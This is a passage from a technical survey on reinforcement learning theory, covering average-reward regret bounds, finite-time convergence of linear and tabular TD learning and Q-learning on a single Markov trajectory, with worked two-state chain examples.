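There may be $A^S$ policies, but the number of phases is much smaller. Each path ended because the transitions for one state-action pair had run out, and playing the policy increases the visits to that pair by at least a third. There can therefore be only about $SA\log T$ phases. A phase of $n$ steps adds regret of order $\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}\,n}$, and adding up the phases gives

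$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\lesssim\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}\,SAT}$$

up to logarithms. UCRL2 has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$ because it builds separate confidence regions for the transition probabilities of each state and action. Ortner's algorithm avoids this by estimating each policy's average reward directly.

However, the published proof has a gap. It shows that the confidence interval holds for any one policy fixed in advance, then applies it to the policy that the algorithm chose because its estimate was high, which is the winning-arm problem from bandit logs. A union bound over all $A^S$ policies would close the gap, but it adds $S\log A$ to the logarithm, which in general brings back the factor of $\sqrt S$. With five actions, a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, the intervals become 22% wider for 10 states and seven times wider for 1,000 states.

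The assumptions are also strong. Every policy must produce a chain that mixes, and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the largest of all their mixing times. This rules out any environment in which the agent can choose to stay where it is, because a policy that always stays put never forgets its starting state. UCRL2's bound allows such environments as long as some policy leads from each state to every other. Coverage comes back as well, since the theorem applies only when

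$$T\ge S^3A\Big(\frac{152\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}\log(16T^2/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}^2}\Big)^2,$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive stationary probability of any state under any policy. Even with two states, two actions, a mixing time of 35 and the largest possible $\mu_{\min}$ of one half, this takes about $3\times10^{13}$ steps at $\delta=0.05$. The algorithm must also know an upper limit on $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ and search through all $A^S$ policies, which Ortner acknowledges is impractical.

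Ortner considers replacing the mixing time with the span, but expects that the bound would then contain the largest span of any policy. In the warehouse example, suppose the robot has to learn which shelf to use in each warehouse. The optimal policy has a span of 1, but a policy that uses the right shelf in one warehouse and earns nothing in the other has a span of about 250,000. Estimating that policy's long-run average reward requires data from many moves between the warehouses, but the robot can find the right shelf in its current warehouse without leaving it.

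## Temporal-difference learning with linear features

If an agent keeps its policy fixed, its states again form a single Markov chain, and the policy's value function can be estimated from a trajectory. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, does this by adjusting its estimate slightly after every step. Dependence between samples causes two problems. Recent states influence the current estimate and also predict the next sample, which biases the adjustments. And if the model can't represent the true value function, the noise comes from fluctuations in how often the chain visits each state as well as from random transitions.

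### The update and its fixed point

The learner models the value of a state as a linear function of its feature vector, $V_\theta(s)=\phi(s)^\top\theta$. After each step it computes the TD error, which compares the prediction for $s_t$ with the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$\delta_t(\theta)=r_t+\gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})-V_\theta(s_t).$$

The simplest version, TD(0), then makes the update

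$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,g_t(\theta_t),\qquad g_t(\theta)=\delta_t(\theta)\,\phi(s_t),$$

with step size $\alpha_t$. A positive TD error means that the step went better than predicted, so the update raises the estimate for $s_t$.

This looks like gradient descent on a squared prediction error, but the target itself contains the current estimate. As Bhandari and colleagues note, the average update is typically not the gradient of any fixed function, so convergence needs its own argument. Let $\bar g(\theta)$ be the mean of $g_t(\theta)$ when $s_t$ has the stationary distribution $\mu$. It is linear in $\theta$:

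$$\bar g(\theta)=b-M\theta,\qquad M=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s)\big(\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s')\big)^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb E[\phi(s)\,r].$$

TD(0) aims for the fixed point $\theta^*$, where $M\theta^*=b$. The average update always points towards it, in the sense that

$$(\theta^*-\theta)^\top\bar g(\theta)\ge(1-\gamma)\,\|V_\theta-V_{\theta^*}\|_\mu^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\mu$ is the root mean square under $\mu$. To see why, let $x$ be the gap $V_{\theta^*}-V_\theta$ at the current state and $x'$ the gap at the next one. The left-hand side equals $\mathbb E[x(x-\gamma x')]$. Since $x$ and $x'$ have the same distribution, $\mathbb E[xx']$ can't exceed $\mathbb E[x^2]$.

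For the two-state chain with $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 in state 1, the true values are 0.76 and 9.24. A learner whose only feature equals 1 in both states must give them the same value. In this case $M=0.1$ and $b=0.5$, so the fixed point is 5, the average of the true values. In general the fixed point differs from the best linear approximation, but its root-mean-square error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times as large, a factor of 2.3 for $\gamma=0.9$.

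### How earlier states bias the update

Much of the theory assumes that each pair $(s_t,s_{t+1})$ is a fresh draw, with $s_t$ from $\mu$. The current parameter $\theta_t$ depends only on earlier draws, so

$$\mathbb E[g_t(\theta_t)\mid\text{past}]=\bar g(\theta_t),$$

and the deviations from $\bar g(\theta_t)$ are martingale differences. On a trajectory this fails, because $\theta_t$ depends on the states that led to $s_t$.

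With the constant feature, the update is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha(r_t-0.1\,\theta_t)$. During a long stay in state 1, the rewards push $\theta_t$ up. So when $\theta_t is high, the chain is probably in state 1, where the next reward will push $\theta_t$ up again. In the long run, for a small constant step size, the covariance between $\theta_t$ and $r_t$ is about $12\alpha$, while for independent samples it is zero. With $\alpha=0.01$, the estimate fluctuates around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.09, compared with 0.11 for independent samples.

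Averaging the parameters over time removes most of this wandering, but it may leave a bias. Suppose the feature is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The fixed point is then 9.17. The parameter changes only when the chain is in state 1, and the update on leaving that state lowers it by $8.17\alpha$ on average. It then stays at the lower value until the chain returns. With a constant step size of 0.1, the long-run average is 8.77, whereas with independent samples it would be 9.17. Györfi and Walk gave an example of such a bias in 1996.

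### Looking back one mixing time

Bhandari and colleagues deal with the bias by comparing the current parameter with an old one. They measure the harm that the noise does at time $t$ by

$$\zeta_t(\theta)=\big(g_t(\theta)-\bar g(\theta)\big)^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

If the chain starts from its stationary distribution, this has mean zero for a fixed $\theta$. We need to bound its mean at $\theta_t$.

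If each update has norm at most $G$ before multiplication by the step size $\alpha$, the parameter moves at most $\alpha\tau G$ in $\tau$ steps. Changing $\theta$ by one unit changes $\zeta_t$ by at most $6G$, so replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_{t-\tau}$ changes $\zeta_t$ by at most $6G^2\tau\alpha$.

The old parameter $\theta_{t-\tau}$ can tell us about $s_t$ only through $s_{t-\tau}$. If the chain is within $m\rho^\tau$ of stationarity after $\tau$ steps, then treating the old parameter and the new sample as independent costs at most $4G^2m\rho^\tau$. Let $\tau(\alpha)$ be the first time at which $m\rho^\tau\le\alpha$. Looking back that far gives

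$$\mathbb E[\zeta_t(\theta_t)]\le G^2\big(4+6\,\tau(\alpha)\big)\,\alpha.$$

For the two-state chain, $\tau(0.01)=194$, which is longer than the usual mixing time of 35 because the remaining dependence has to be as small as the step size.

The squared distance to $\theta^*$ changes at each step by $2\alpha\zeta_t$, plus a term of at most $\alpha^2G^2$ for the length of the update, minus the progress that the average update makes. Noise and bias together therefore add at most

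$$2\alpha\cdot G^2(4+6\tau)\alpha+\alpha^2G^2=(9+12\tau)\,G^2\alpha^2.$$

(The paper's displayed recursion has $5+6\tau$ because it omits the factor of 2, but its lemmas and its theorem agree on $9+12\tau$.)

Adding a projection step to the algorithm guarantees a finite $G$. If an update takes the parameter outside the ball of radius $R$ around zero, this step moves it back into the ball. With rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$ and features of length at most 1, one can take $G=r_{\max}+2R$. The ball must contain $\theta^*$, which the learner doesn't know.

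### What dependence costs in the bounds

Comparing the bounds for independent samples with those for a trajectory shows the effect most clearly. Let $E_0=\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2$ be the initial squared error and $\sigma^2=\mathbb E\|g_t(\theta^*)\|^2$ the noise at the fixed point. Let $\omega$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_s\mu(s)\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$. With one feature per state, $\omega$ is the smallest stationary probability, so it measures coverage.

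| Step size | Independent samples | One trajectory, with projection |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt T$ | $\dfrac{E_0+2\sigma^2}{\sqrt T(1-\gamma)}$ | $\dfrac{E_0+G^2(9+12\,\tau(1/\sqrt T))}{2\sqrt T(1-\gamma)}$ |
| constant $\alpha$ | $e^{-\alpha(1-\gamma)\omega T}E_0+\dfrac{2\alpha\sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)\omega}$ | $e^{-2\alpha(1-\gamma)\omega T}E_0+\dfrac{\alpha G^2(9+12\,\tau(\alpha))}{2(1-\gamma)\omega}$ |
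| decreasing like $1/t$ | $\dfrac{\max\{8\sigma^2/\omega,\;16E_0\}}{(1-\gamma)^2\omega\,(T+T_0)}$ | $\dfrac{G^2(9+24\,\tau(\alpha_T))(1+\log T)}{(1-\gamma)^2\omega\,T}$ |

Here $T_0=16/((1-\gamma)^2\omega)$. The top row bounds the mean squared error between the averaged parameter's predicted values and $V_{\theta^*}$. The middle row bounds the squared distance between the last parameter and $\theta^*$. In the bottom row, the bound for independent samples applies to the last parameter, and the other bound applies to the averaged parameter's predicted values.

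The initial error fades faster in the trajectory column because projection limits the size of the updates. Without projection, the proof for independent samples uses half of the average progress to control updates that grow with the parameter. But the projected bounds depend on $G^2$, the largest possible squared update, whereas the others depend on the variance $\sigma^2$.

With the constant feature, $\sigma^2=0.25$. The smallest ball that contains $\theta^*$ has $R=5$, which gives $G^2=121$. With a constant step size of 0.01, the bound's noise term for independent samples is 0.05, four times the true long-run value of 0.0125. For a trajectory, it is about 14,000, while the true value is 1.2. No parameter in the ball can have a squared error above 100. With step size $1/\sqrt T$, the bound falls below 1 only after about $3\times10^{13}$ steps.

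A learner that doesn't know how large $\theta^*$ is needs a larger ball. Bhandari and colleagues show that

$$\|\theta^*\|\le\frac{2r_{\max}}{\sqrt\omega\,(1-\gamma)^{3/2}},$$

which is 63 for the constant feature. Using this as the radius raises $G^2$ from 121 to about 16,000.

Their proof assumes exponential mixing from every starting state, but the look-back step needs only the average distance from stationarity, which is the $\beta$-mixing coefficient from the blocking argument. The same argument therefore covers chains on infinite state spaces that mix only polynomially. If the coefficient falls like $k^{-q}$, then $\tau(\alpha)$ grows like $\alpha^{-1/q}$ instead of $\log(1/\alpha)$. For $q=2$, a step size of $1/\sqrt T$ gives an error bound of order $T^{-1/4}$, and a smaller step size of $T^{-2/3}$ improves this to $T^{-1/3}$. For $q\le1$, the bound doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

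### When the TD error has mean zero

These bounds multiply all of the noise by the mixing time, but some of it may be martingale noise. Writing $M_t=\phi(s_t)(\phi(s_t)-\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}))^\top$ gives

$$g_t(\theta_t)-\bar g(\theta_t)=g_t(\theta^*)+(M-M_t)(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

The term $(M-M_t)(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ shrinks as the estimate improves, so in a long run $g_t(\theta^*)$ dominates.

If the model can represent the true value function $V$, then $V_{\theta^*}=V$. By the definition of $V$,

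$$\mathbb E[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\mid s_t=s]=0\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

The TD errors at $\theta^*$ are then martingale differences, however slowly the chain mixes. If each state in the example has its own feature, the TD error from state 0 is −0.076 when the chain stays and 7.55 when it switches, so its conditional mean is $0.99\times(-0.076)+0.01\times7.55\approx0$.

If the model is misspecified, the condition for the fixed point is much weaker:

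$$\sum_s\mu(s)\,\phi(s)\,\mathbb E[\delta_t(\theta^*)\mid s_t=s]=0.$$

With the constant feature, the TD error is always 0.5 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 0. These errors average to zero in the long run, but neither has mean zero given the current state. Their sum is the number of visits to state 1 minus half the number of steps, so the error of the estimate is the error in the observed share of visits to state 1, divided by $M=0.1$.

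The usual large-sample formula gives the following standard errors after 10,000 steps, for TD with suitably decreasing step sizes and averaging:

| Features | Target | Independent samples | One trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| One per state | 0.76 and 9.24 | 0.10 for each value | 0.10 for each value |

Adding a parameter makes the trajectory estimate five times more precise. With independent samples it makes the estimate half as precise.

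Looking further ahead can reduce the error from misspecification. TD($\lambda$) combines targets that use one, two, three or more rewards before using the value estimate, and a larger $\lambda$ gives longer targets more weight. For $\gamma=0.9$, setting $\lambda=0.9$ lowers the factor relative to the best linear approximation from 2.3 to 1.14. With the constant feature, though, every amount of look-ahead gives the same answer, ten times the average reward, with the same standard error of 0.50. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) studies how mixing, misspecification and look-ahead interact when the learner uses kernel methods, which allow infinitely many features.

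### Least-squares temporal differences

Least-squares TD (LSTD) has no step size. It keeps the whole record and solves

$$\sum_t\phi(s_t)\big(\phi(s_t)-\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})\big)^\top\hat\theta=\sum_tr_t\,\phi(s_t),$$

which replaces $M$ and $b$ by averages over the data. The price is computation, since the learner has to store and solve a $d\times d$ system, while TD(0) needs only a few operations per feature at each step.

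An intermediate approach runs TD updates on transitions drawn at random from a stored batch, as in *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation* (2013). Given the batch, the draws are independent, so the noise around the LSTD solution is martingale noise again. The distance between the LSTD solution and $\theta^*$ still depends on how representative the batch is.

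In 2010 Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos avoided mixing assumptions by changing what the bound measures. Their pathwise LSTD differs from ordinary LSTD only in setting the value after the last state to zero. Let $v$ contain the true values of the $n$ visited states, $\hat v$ their estimates, and $\eta$ the TD errors of the true value function. Let $\hat\Pi$ be the least-squares projection onto the features of the visited states, and $\|\cdot\|_n$ the root mean square over those states.

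Moving from each state to the next shifts a vector of predictions by one place, which can't increase its length. The estimate therefore satisfies

$$\|\hat v-\hat\Pi v\|_n\le\gamma\,\|\hat v-v\|_n+\|\hat\Pi\eta\|_n.$$

By Pythagoras, $\|\hat v-v\|_n^2=\|v-\hat\Pi v\|_n^2+\|\hat v-\hat\Pi v\|_n^2$, and combining the two gives

$$\|\hat v-v\|_n\le\frac{\|v-\hat\Pi v\|_n}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}+\frac{\|\hat\Pi\eta\|_n}{1-\gamma}.$$

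Apart from the last entry, $\eta$ consists of martingale differences, even if the features can't represent $V$. Its projection $\hat\Pi\eta$ is therefore of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ by a martingale bound like the self-normalised one, which requires the features to have varied enough along the trajectory but doesn't require mixing.

The comparison needs no mixing assumption because it measures error on the visited states rather than under the stationary distribution. Suppose the two-state chain spends 55% of the trajectory in state 1. With the constant feature, LSTD returns 5.5, which is close to the best constant for the visited states, 5.42. The best constant for the stationary distribution is 5.

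Mixing matters again when one extends the guarantee to states that the trajectory didn't visit. A chain that starts in state 0 has a 37% chance of staying there for 100 steps, in which case LSTD estimates both values as zero. The error is then 0.76 on the visited states but 6.6 under the stationary distribution.

*Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)* (2014) bounds the error under the stationary distribution directly and assumes a $\beta$-mixing chain. It shows a cost of looking ahead. The estimation error contains the factor

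$$\sqrt{1+\Big\lceil\frac{\log(n-1)}{\log(1/(\lambda\gamma))}\Big\rceil},$$

because each term now involves a stretch of the trajectory. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 6.7 at $\lambda=0.9$, compared with 1 at $\lambda=0$.

### Removing the projection

Practitioners don't project TD estimates, so bounds for projected TD apply to a different algorithm from the one they use. Without projection, the look-back argument becomes circular. It needs bounded updates, but updates grow with the size of the parameter, so bounding them requires first bounding the parameter.

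Srikant and Ying removed the projection in 2019 by using the pull towards $\theta^*$, which is at least $\omega(1-\gamma)$ per unit of distance and step size. Mitra (2024), in *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gives a shorter proof by induction. Suppose the mean squared distance from $\theta^*$ has never exceeded some bound $B$. The look-back argument then limits the effect of dependence at the next step to order $\alpha^2\tau B$, while the pull reduces the squared distance by about $2\alpha\omega(1-\gamma)B$ when it is close to $B$. The distance therefore stays below $B$ if

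$$\alpha\le\frac{\omega(1-\gamma)}{C\tau}$$

for a constant $C\ge8$. Dependence now limits the step size as well as adding to the error, so the learner has to know both $\tau$ and $\omega$.

Small changes to the features can make $\omega$ tiny. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives an example with two states, a constant feature, and a second feature equal to $\epsilon$ in one state and $-\epsilon$ in the other. The stationary distribution is uniform, but $\omega=\epsilon^2$. Bounds that decrease like $1/(\omega^2T)$ can then be worse than a bound of order $1/\sqrt T$ until $T$ is very large.

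They therefore prove a $1/\sqrt T$ bound without projection that doesn't depend on $\omega$. The step size is

$$\frac{1}{c\,\phi_\infty^2\,\log T\,\log(t+3)\,\sqrt{t+1}},$$

where $\phi_\infty$ bounds the length of the features and $c$ must exceed about 40. These steps are small enough that their squares add up to a finite total, so a bound on all earlier parameters implies the same bound on the next one. In simulations with smaller values of $c$, some runs blew up, with squared parameters above $10^{12}$. Controlling the step size is therefore a real concern, although the threshold of 40 comes from the proof.

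### Step sizes without the mixing time

That step size doesn't depend on the mixing time, but the theorem requires $\log T\ge2/\log^3(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the rate at which the chain approaches stationarity. For the two-state chain, $\rho=0.98$, so $T$ must be at least about $10^{105{,}000}$ steps. Lee and Orabona argue that earlier bounds of this kind are similarly limited, since they reach the rate $1/\sqrt T$ only once $T$ is large relative to the mixing time.

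A second paper by Lee and Orabona, the one that uses the Poisson equation, puts the mixing time back into the step size. In return, its bounds hold with high probability, where Bhandari and colleagues and Mitra bound only expected errors. One sequence of steps proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}\,\log(t+3)\,\sqrt{t+1}}$$

achieves whichever is smaller of $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}/\sqrt T$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}^2/(\omega T)$, up to logarithms and problem constants, without knowledge of $\omega$. (This $\omega$ includes the factor $1-\gamma$.) At 95% confidence the proof divides the steps by a further constant of about 8,000. For the two-state chain with the constant feature, 10,000 steps would on average move the estimate from 0 by less than 0.0001, when the target is 5. The paper also gives steps that don't require $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$, but the constants in the bound then grow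 doubly exponentially with it.

Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, shrink the step size exponentially over a run of planned length $T$:

$$\alpha_t=\alpha_0\,T^{-t/T}.$$

The last step size is $1/T$ times the initial one. Early steps are large enough to move away from a bad start, and late steps are small enough to suppress noise, so the guarantee holds for the final parameter without averaging. The initial step size $\alpha_0$ doesn't depend on the mixing time, but for ordinary TD(0) it depends on $\omega$. Adding a regularization term of strength $1/\sqrt T$ that pulls the parameter towards zero removes the dependence on $\omega$ too.

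In exchange, the bound includes a factor of $e^{m/\log(1/\rho)}$. For the two-state chain, where $m=0.5$, this factor is about $6\times10^{10}$, and the theorem applies only after $3\times10^{21}$ steps. Li and colleagues suspect that the exponential factor comes from their proof rather than the algorithm.

Other methods update only on samples spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. Their step size need not depend on $\omega$ or the mixing time, but choosing the spacing still requires knowing the mixing time.

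### The variance that remains

A sharper analysis would multiply only the correlated part of the noise. Wu, Wei and Rinaldo (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification for Markov chain induced martingales*, start with functions $f(s_{t-1},s_t)$ that have mean zero given $s_{t-1}$, such as the scores for the switch question. Suppose that $f$ has length at most $F$ and mean squared length $v$ under the stationary distribution. If the chain starts there, the average of $n$ terms has length at most of order

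$$\sqrt{\frac{v\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{F\log^{3/4}(1/\delta)}{(1-\lambda)^{1/4}\,n^{3/4}}+\frac{F\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $1-\lambda$ is the spectral gap. The first term is the same as for independent data. The gap enters only because the conditional variance can change from state to state. Its average over the trajectory differs from $v$ by about $F^2/\sqrt{(1-\lambda)n}$, and taking the square root and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the second term.

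To apply this to TD, they first use the Poisson equation to turn the noise into a martingale. With steps proportional to $t^{-a}$ for some $a$ between ½ and 1, the averaged parameter satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\bar\theta_T-\theta^*\|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{T}\log\frac1\delta}+\text{terms that shrink faster than }\frac{1}{\sqrt T},\qquad\Lambda=M^{-1}\Gamma M^{-\top}.$$

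The matrix $\Gamma$ is the sum of the covariances of $g_t(\theta^*)$ with itself over all time lags. If the features can represent $V$, all covariances between different times vanish, and mixing affects only the terms that decay faster. With the constant feature, slow mixing raises $\Gamma$ from 0.25 to 24.75, which accounts for the tenfold difference in the standard errors above. The initial step size must still depend on $\delta$ and the unknown properties of the problem.

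Wu and colleagues also bound how far the distribution of the averaged estimate is from normal. For steps proportional to $t^{-3/4}$, the normal approximation's error in the probability of any convex set is at most of order $T^{-1/4}\log T$. At $T=10{,}000$ this is 0.92 before multiplying by a constant that depends on the problem, so the theorem can't yet justify a confidence region for a run of that length. They prove that steps that shrink faster than $t^{-3/4}$ can't improve the order of the normal approximation's error. This lower bound doesn't apply to the accuracy of the estimate itself. Building a confidence region also requires an estimate of $\Lambda$, and they list finding a good one as an open problem.

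The two chains from the discussion of misspecified regression show that no algorithm can avoid the correlated part of $\Gamma$. No test can reliably tell the chains apart using a trajectory of 10,000 steps, but with the constant feature their fixed points are 5 and 4.76. So for at least one of the chains, any algorithm has a probability above 30% of missing the fixed point by 0.12 or more. An error of 0.12 is more than twice the standard error for independent samples, which is 0.05.

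Mou, Pananjady, Wainwright and Bartlett proved a general result of this type in 2021 for linear stochastic approximation, the class of algorithms that includes TD($\lambda$). Their lower bound depends on the particular chain and features rather than the worst case, and an averaged version of the algorithm matches it in the leading term.

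## Tabular TD and Q-learning

With few enough states, a learner can keep a table with a separate estimate for each state or state-action pair. A table can represent the true value function exactly, so the TD errors at the true values are martingale differences, and slow mixing doesn't inflate the noise in a long run. But the trajectory still has to visit every entry often enough, because an entry it never reaches keeps its initial value.

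Tabular TD(0) changes only the entry for the current state:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big].$$

Q-learning does the same for the optimal action values. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and the update for the current pair is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\big].$$

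Theorists call these updates asynchronous because each step changes only the visited entry. In the synchronous version, each step changes every entry, using a fresh next state that a simulator supplies for each one.

Assume a fixed behaviour policy chooses the actions. The state-action pairs then form a single Markov chain, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest stationary probability of any pair. If there is only one action, Q-learning reduces to TD(0). Most of the guarantees below are that every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, including entries for states the chain rarely visits.

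### Following a single entry

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, use a Markov-chain inequality only to count visits. Suppose the trajectory has visited the pair $(s,a)$ a total of $K$ times. Let $s'_k$ be the state that followed the $k$th visit, $V_k(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$ the value estimates just before that update, and $V^*$ the optimal values. With a constant step size, the error $Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)$ is

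$$\underbrace{(1-\alpha)^K\big[Q_0(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big]}_{\text{initial error}}+\gamma\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha(1-\alpha)^{K-k}\Big(\underbrace{V^*(s'_k)-\mathbb E[V^*(s')\mid s,a]}_{\text{transition noise}}+\underbrace{V_k(s'_k)-V^*(s'_k)}_{\text{error at the next state}}\Big).$$

The transition noise is a weighted sum of martingale differences. It involves only the fixed function $V^*$, so the proof needs no cover. Li and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality for each fixed $K$, then use the union bound described earlier to handle the random count $K$. The squared weights $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{K-k}$ sum to at most $\alpha$, so the noise in every entry is at most of order $\sqrt\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, up to logarithms, with no dependence on the mixing time.

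The error at the next state is at most the largest error in the table, and the update multiplies it by $\gamma$. If $x$ is the largest error after a long run, then $x$ is at most the noise plus $\gamma x$, and therefore at most the noise divided by $1-\gamma$. The error settles at a floor of order

$$\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A step size of about $(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2$ reduces this floor to $\varepsilon$. We must still show that the number of visits $K$ is large enough for the initial error to disappear.

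### Counting visits

For a chain of $N$ state-action pairs, Li and colleagues show that a run of

$$t\ge\frac{443\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}}\log\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

steps is enough for every visit count to be within 50% of its expected value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from any starting state.

The proof uses a Bernstein-type inequality by Paulin. The count of a pair with stationary probability $\mu$ has mean $t\mu$ and variance at most of order $t\mu\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. The standard deviation is therefore small compared with the mean once $t$ is well above $t_{\mathrm{mix}}/\mu$. A Hoeffding-type inequality, which ignores the variance, would require $t$ well above $t_{\mathrm{mix}}/\mu^2$.

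The count only needs to be accurate to within 50%, however small $\varepsilon$ is, because it only determines how many times the old error has shrunk. This is why the mixing time adds to the required sample size only once here. In the share question, the count was itself the quantity being estimated, so a more accurate answer required a more accurate count.

For the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01, the lemma requires about 157,000 steps at 95% confidence. The normal approximation suggests that 1,500 steps would be enough.

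### How many samples Q-learning needs

In $1/(\alpha\mu_{\min})$ steps, even the rarest entry receives about $1/\alpha$ visits, enough to replace most of its old value. The new targets have an error of up to $\gamma$ times the previous largest error, so it takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ such rounds to shrink the error by a constant factor. The total is of order $1/((1-\gamma)\alpha\mu_{\min})$. The proof also limits the step size to about $1/t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, so that each round is long enough for the visit counts to be reliable. Substituting the two limits on $\alpha$ gives the sample complexity

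$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Mixing dominates only if $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ exceeds $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, which is a million steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. An earlier bound by Qu and Wierman, also from 2020, was of order $t_{\mathrm{mix}}/(\mu_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$, so slow mixing raised the cost at every level of accuracy.

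The constant step size depends on the mixing time, but Li and colleagues also give a schedule that doesn't. They estimate $\mu_{\min}$ from the count of the least-visited pair and lower the step size in stages, roughly like $\log t/(\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)t)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is important because it makes the initial error shrink faster. With a step size of $1/k$ at an entry's $k$th visit, the estimate would be a plain average of its targets, including the early ones that contain the initial error. Reducing that error tenfold would then take about five billion visits, even with a single state and $\gamma=0.9$.

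In 2024, Gen Li and co-authors reduced the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the fourth in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, with the same mixing term. For synchronous Q-learning, the fourth power is the best possible when there are at least two actions. The update takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and the error then spreads to other entries. Chen and colleagues list standard Q-learning among the methods that do not reach the optimal sample complexity in some regimes.

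A variant with variance reduction achieves the third power, which matches the lower bound for independent samples. The learner occasionally freezes a copy of its table and uses a batch of transitions to estimate the expected next-state value under that copy. Between these pauses, each update uses the batch estimate plus the difference between the current and the frozen value at the observed next state. This difference is small when the two tables are close, so it adds little noise. For $\varepsilon\le1$, Li and colleagues prove a sample complexity of

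$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

### Q-learning as a switching system

The maximum in the update also makes Q-learning nonlinear, because the maximizing action can change whenever the table changes. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) treats the error as a linear system whose matrix switches over time.

This works because the difference between two maxima is always a weighted average of the differences between entries. Suppose a state has estimated action values of 3 and 5, while the true ones are 4 and 2. The maxima differ by $5-4=1$. The entries differ by −1 and 3, and equal weights give 1 again. The weights define a policy $\nu_k$, and if each visited pair is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the error follows

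$$Q_{k+1}-Q^*=\big(I-\alpha D+\alpha\gamma DP^{\nu_k}\big)(Q_k-Q^*)+\alpha w_k.$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix of sampling probabilities, $P^{\nu}$ contains the transition probabilities between pairs under policy $\nu$, and the $w_k$ are martingale differences.

The joint spectral radius is the slowest exponential rate at which such a system can shrink, over all switching orders. It is hard to compute for general matrices, but Lee proves that for Q-learning it equals the rate of the slowest single deterministic policy. It is at most $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest sampling probability, and can be smaller.

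The noise part of the bound is less precise. Like the floor in Li and colleagues' analysis, it is of order $\sqrt\alpha$, but its factors are large. For the two-state example with $\gamma=0.9$ and one action, Lee's noise floor is about $3{,}400\sqrt\alpha$, while the true standard deviation of each entry is about $1.6\sqrt\alpha$. Lee presents the approach as a new way to study convergence and doesn't claim better error bounds in general.

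The noise $w_k$ also includes the randomness in which entry the learner updates. On a single trajectory, this randomness causes the same kind of bias as in linear TD. The look-back argument would bound that bias by a term proportional to the step size times a mixing time, but following each entry from visit to visit avoids this term.

### Reading the trajectory backward

Ordinary TD(0) has no maximum in its update, and it can achieve a cubic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ without variance reduction. Peng (2026) proves this for a single trajectory in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*. Li and colleagues' proof is too pessimistic because it allows every next state to have the largest error in the table. Peng instead tracks exactly how each piece of noise spreads through the table.

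Let $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ be the TD error at the true value function $V$, and let $e_s$ be the vector with a 1 for state $s$ and zeros elsewhere. After $T$ steps the estimate $V_T$ satisfies

$$V_T-V=\Phi_{T,0}\,(V_0-V)+\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Phi_{T,t+1}\,e_{s_t}\,\delta_t.$$

The matrix $\Phi_{T,t+1}$ is the combined effect of all updates after step $t$. Both $\Phi_{T,t+1}$ and $\delta_t$ depend on where the chain goes next, so their products are not martingale differences even though the $\delta_t$ are.

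In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, a switch out of state 0 gives a TD error of 7.55. The chain then takes about 100 steps to return, during which the entry for state 0 doesn't change. Staying in state 0 gives an error of −0.076, and the next update overwrites part of it. The large positive errors therefore affect the entry for slightly longer than the small negative ones.

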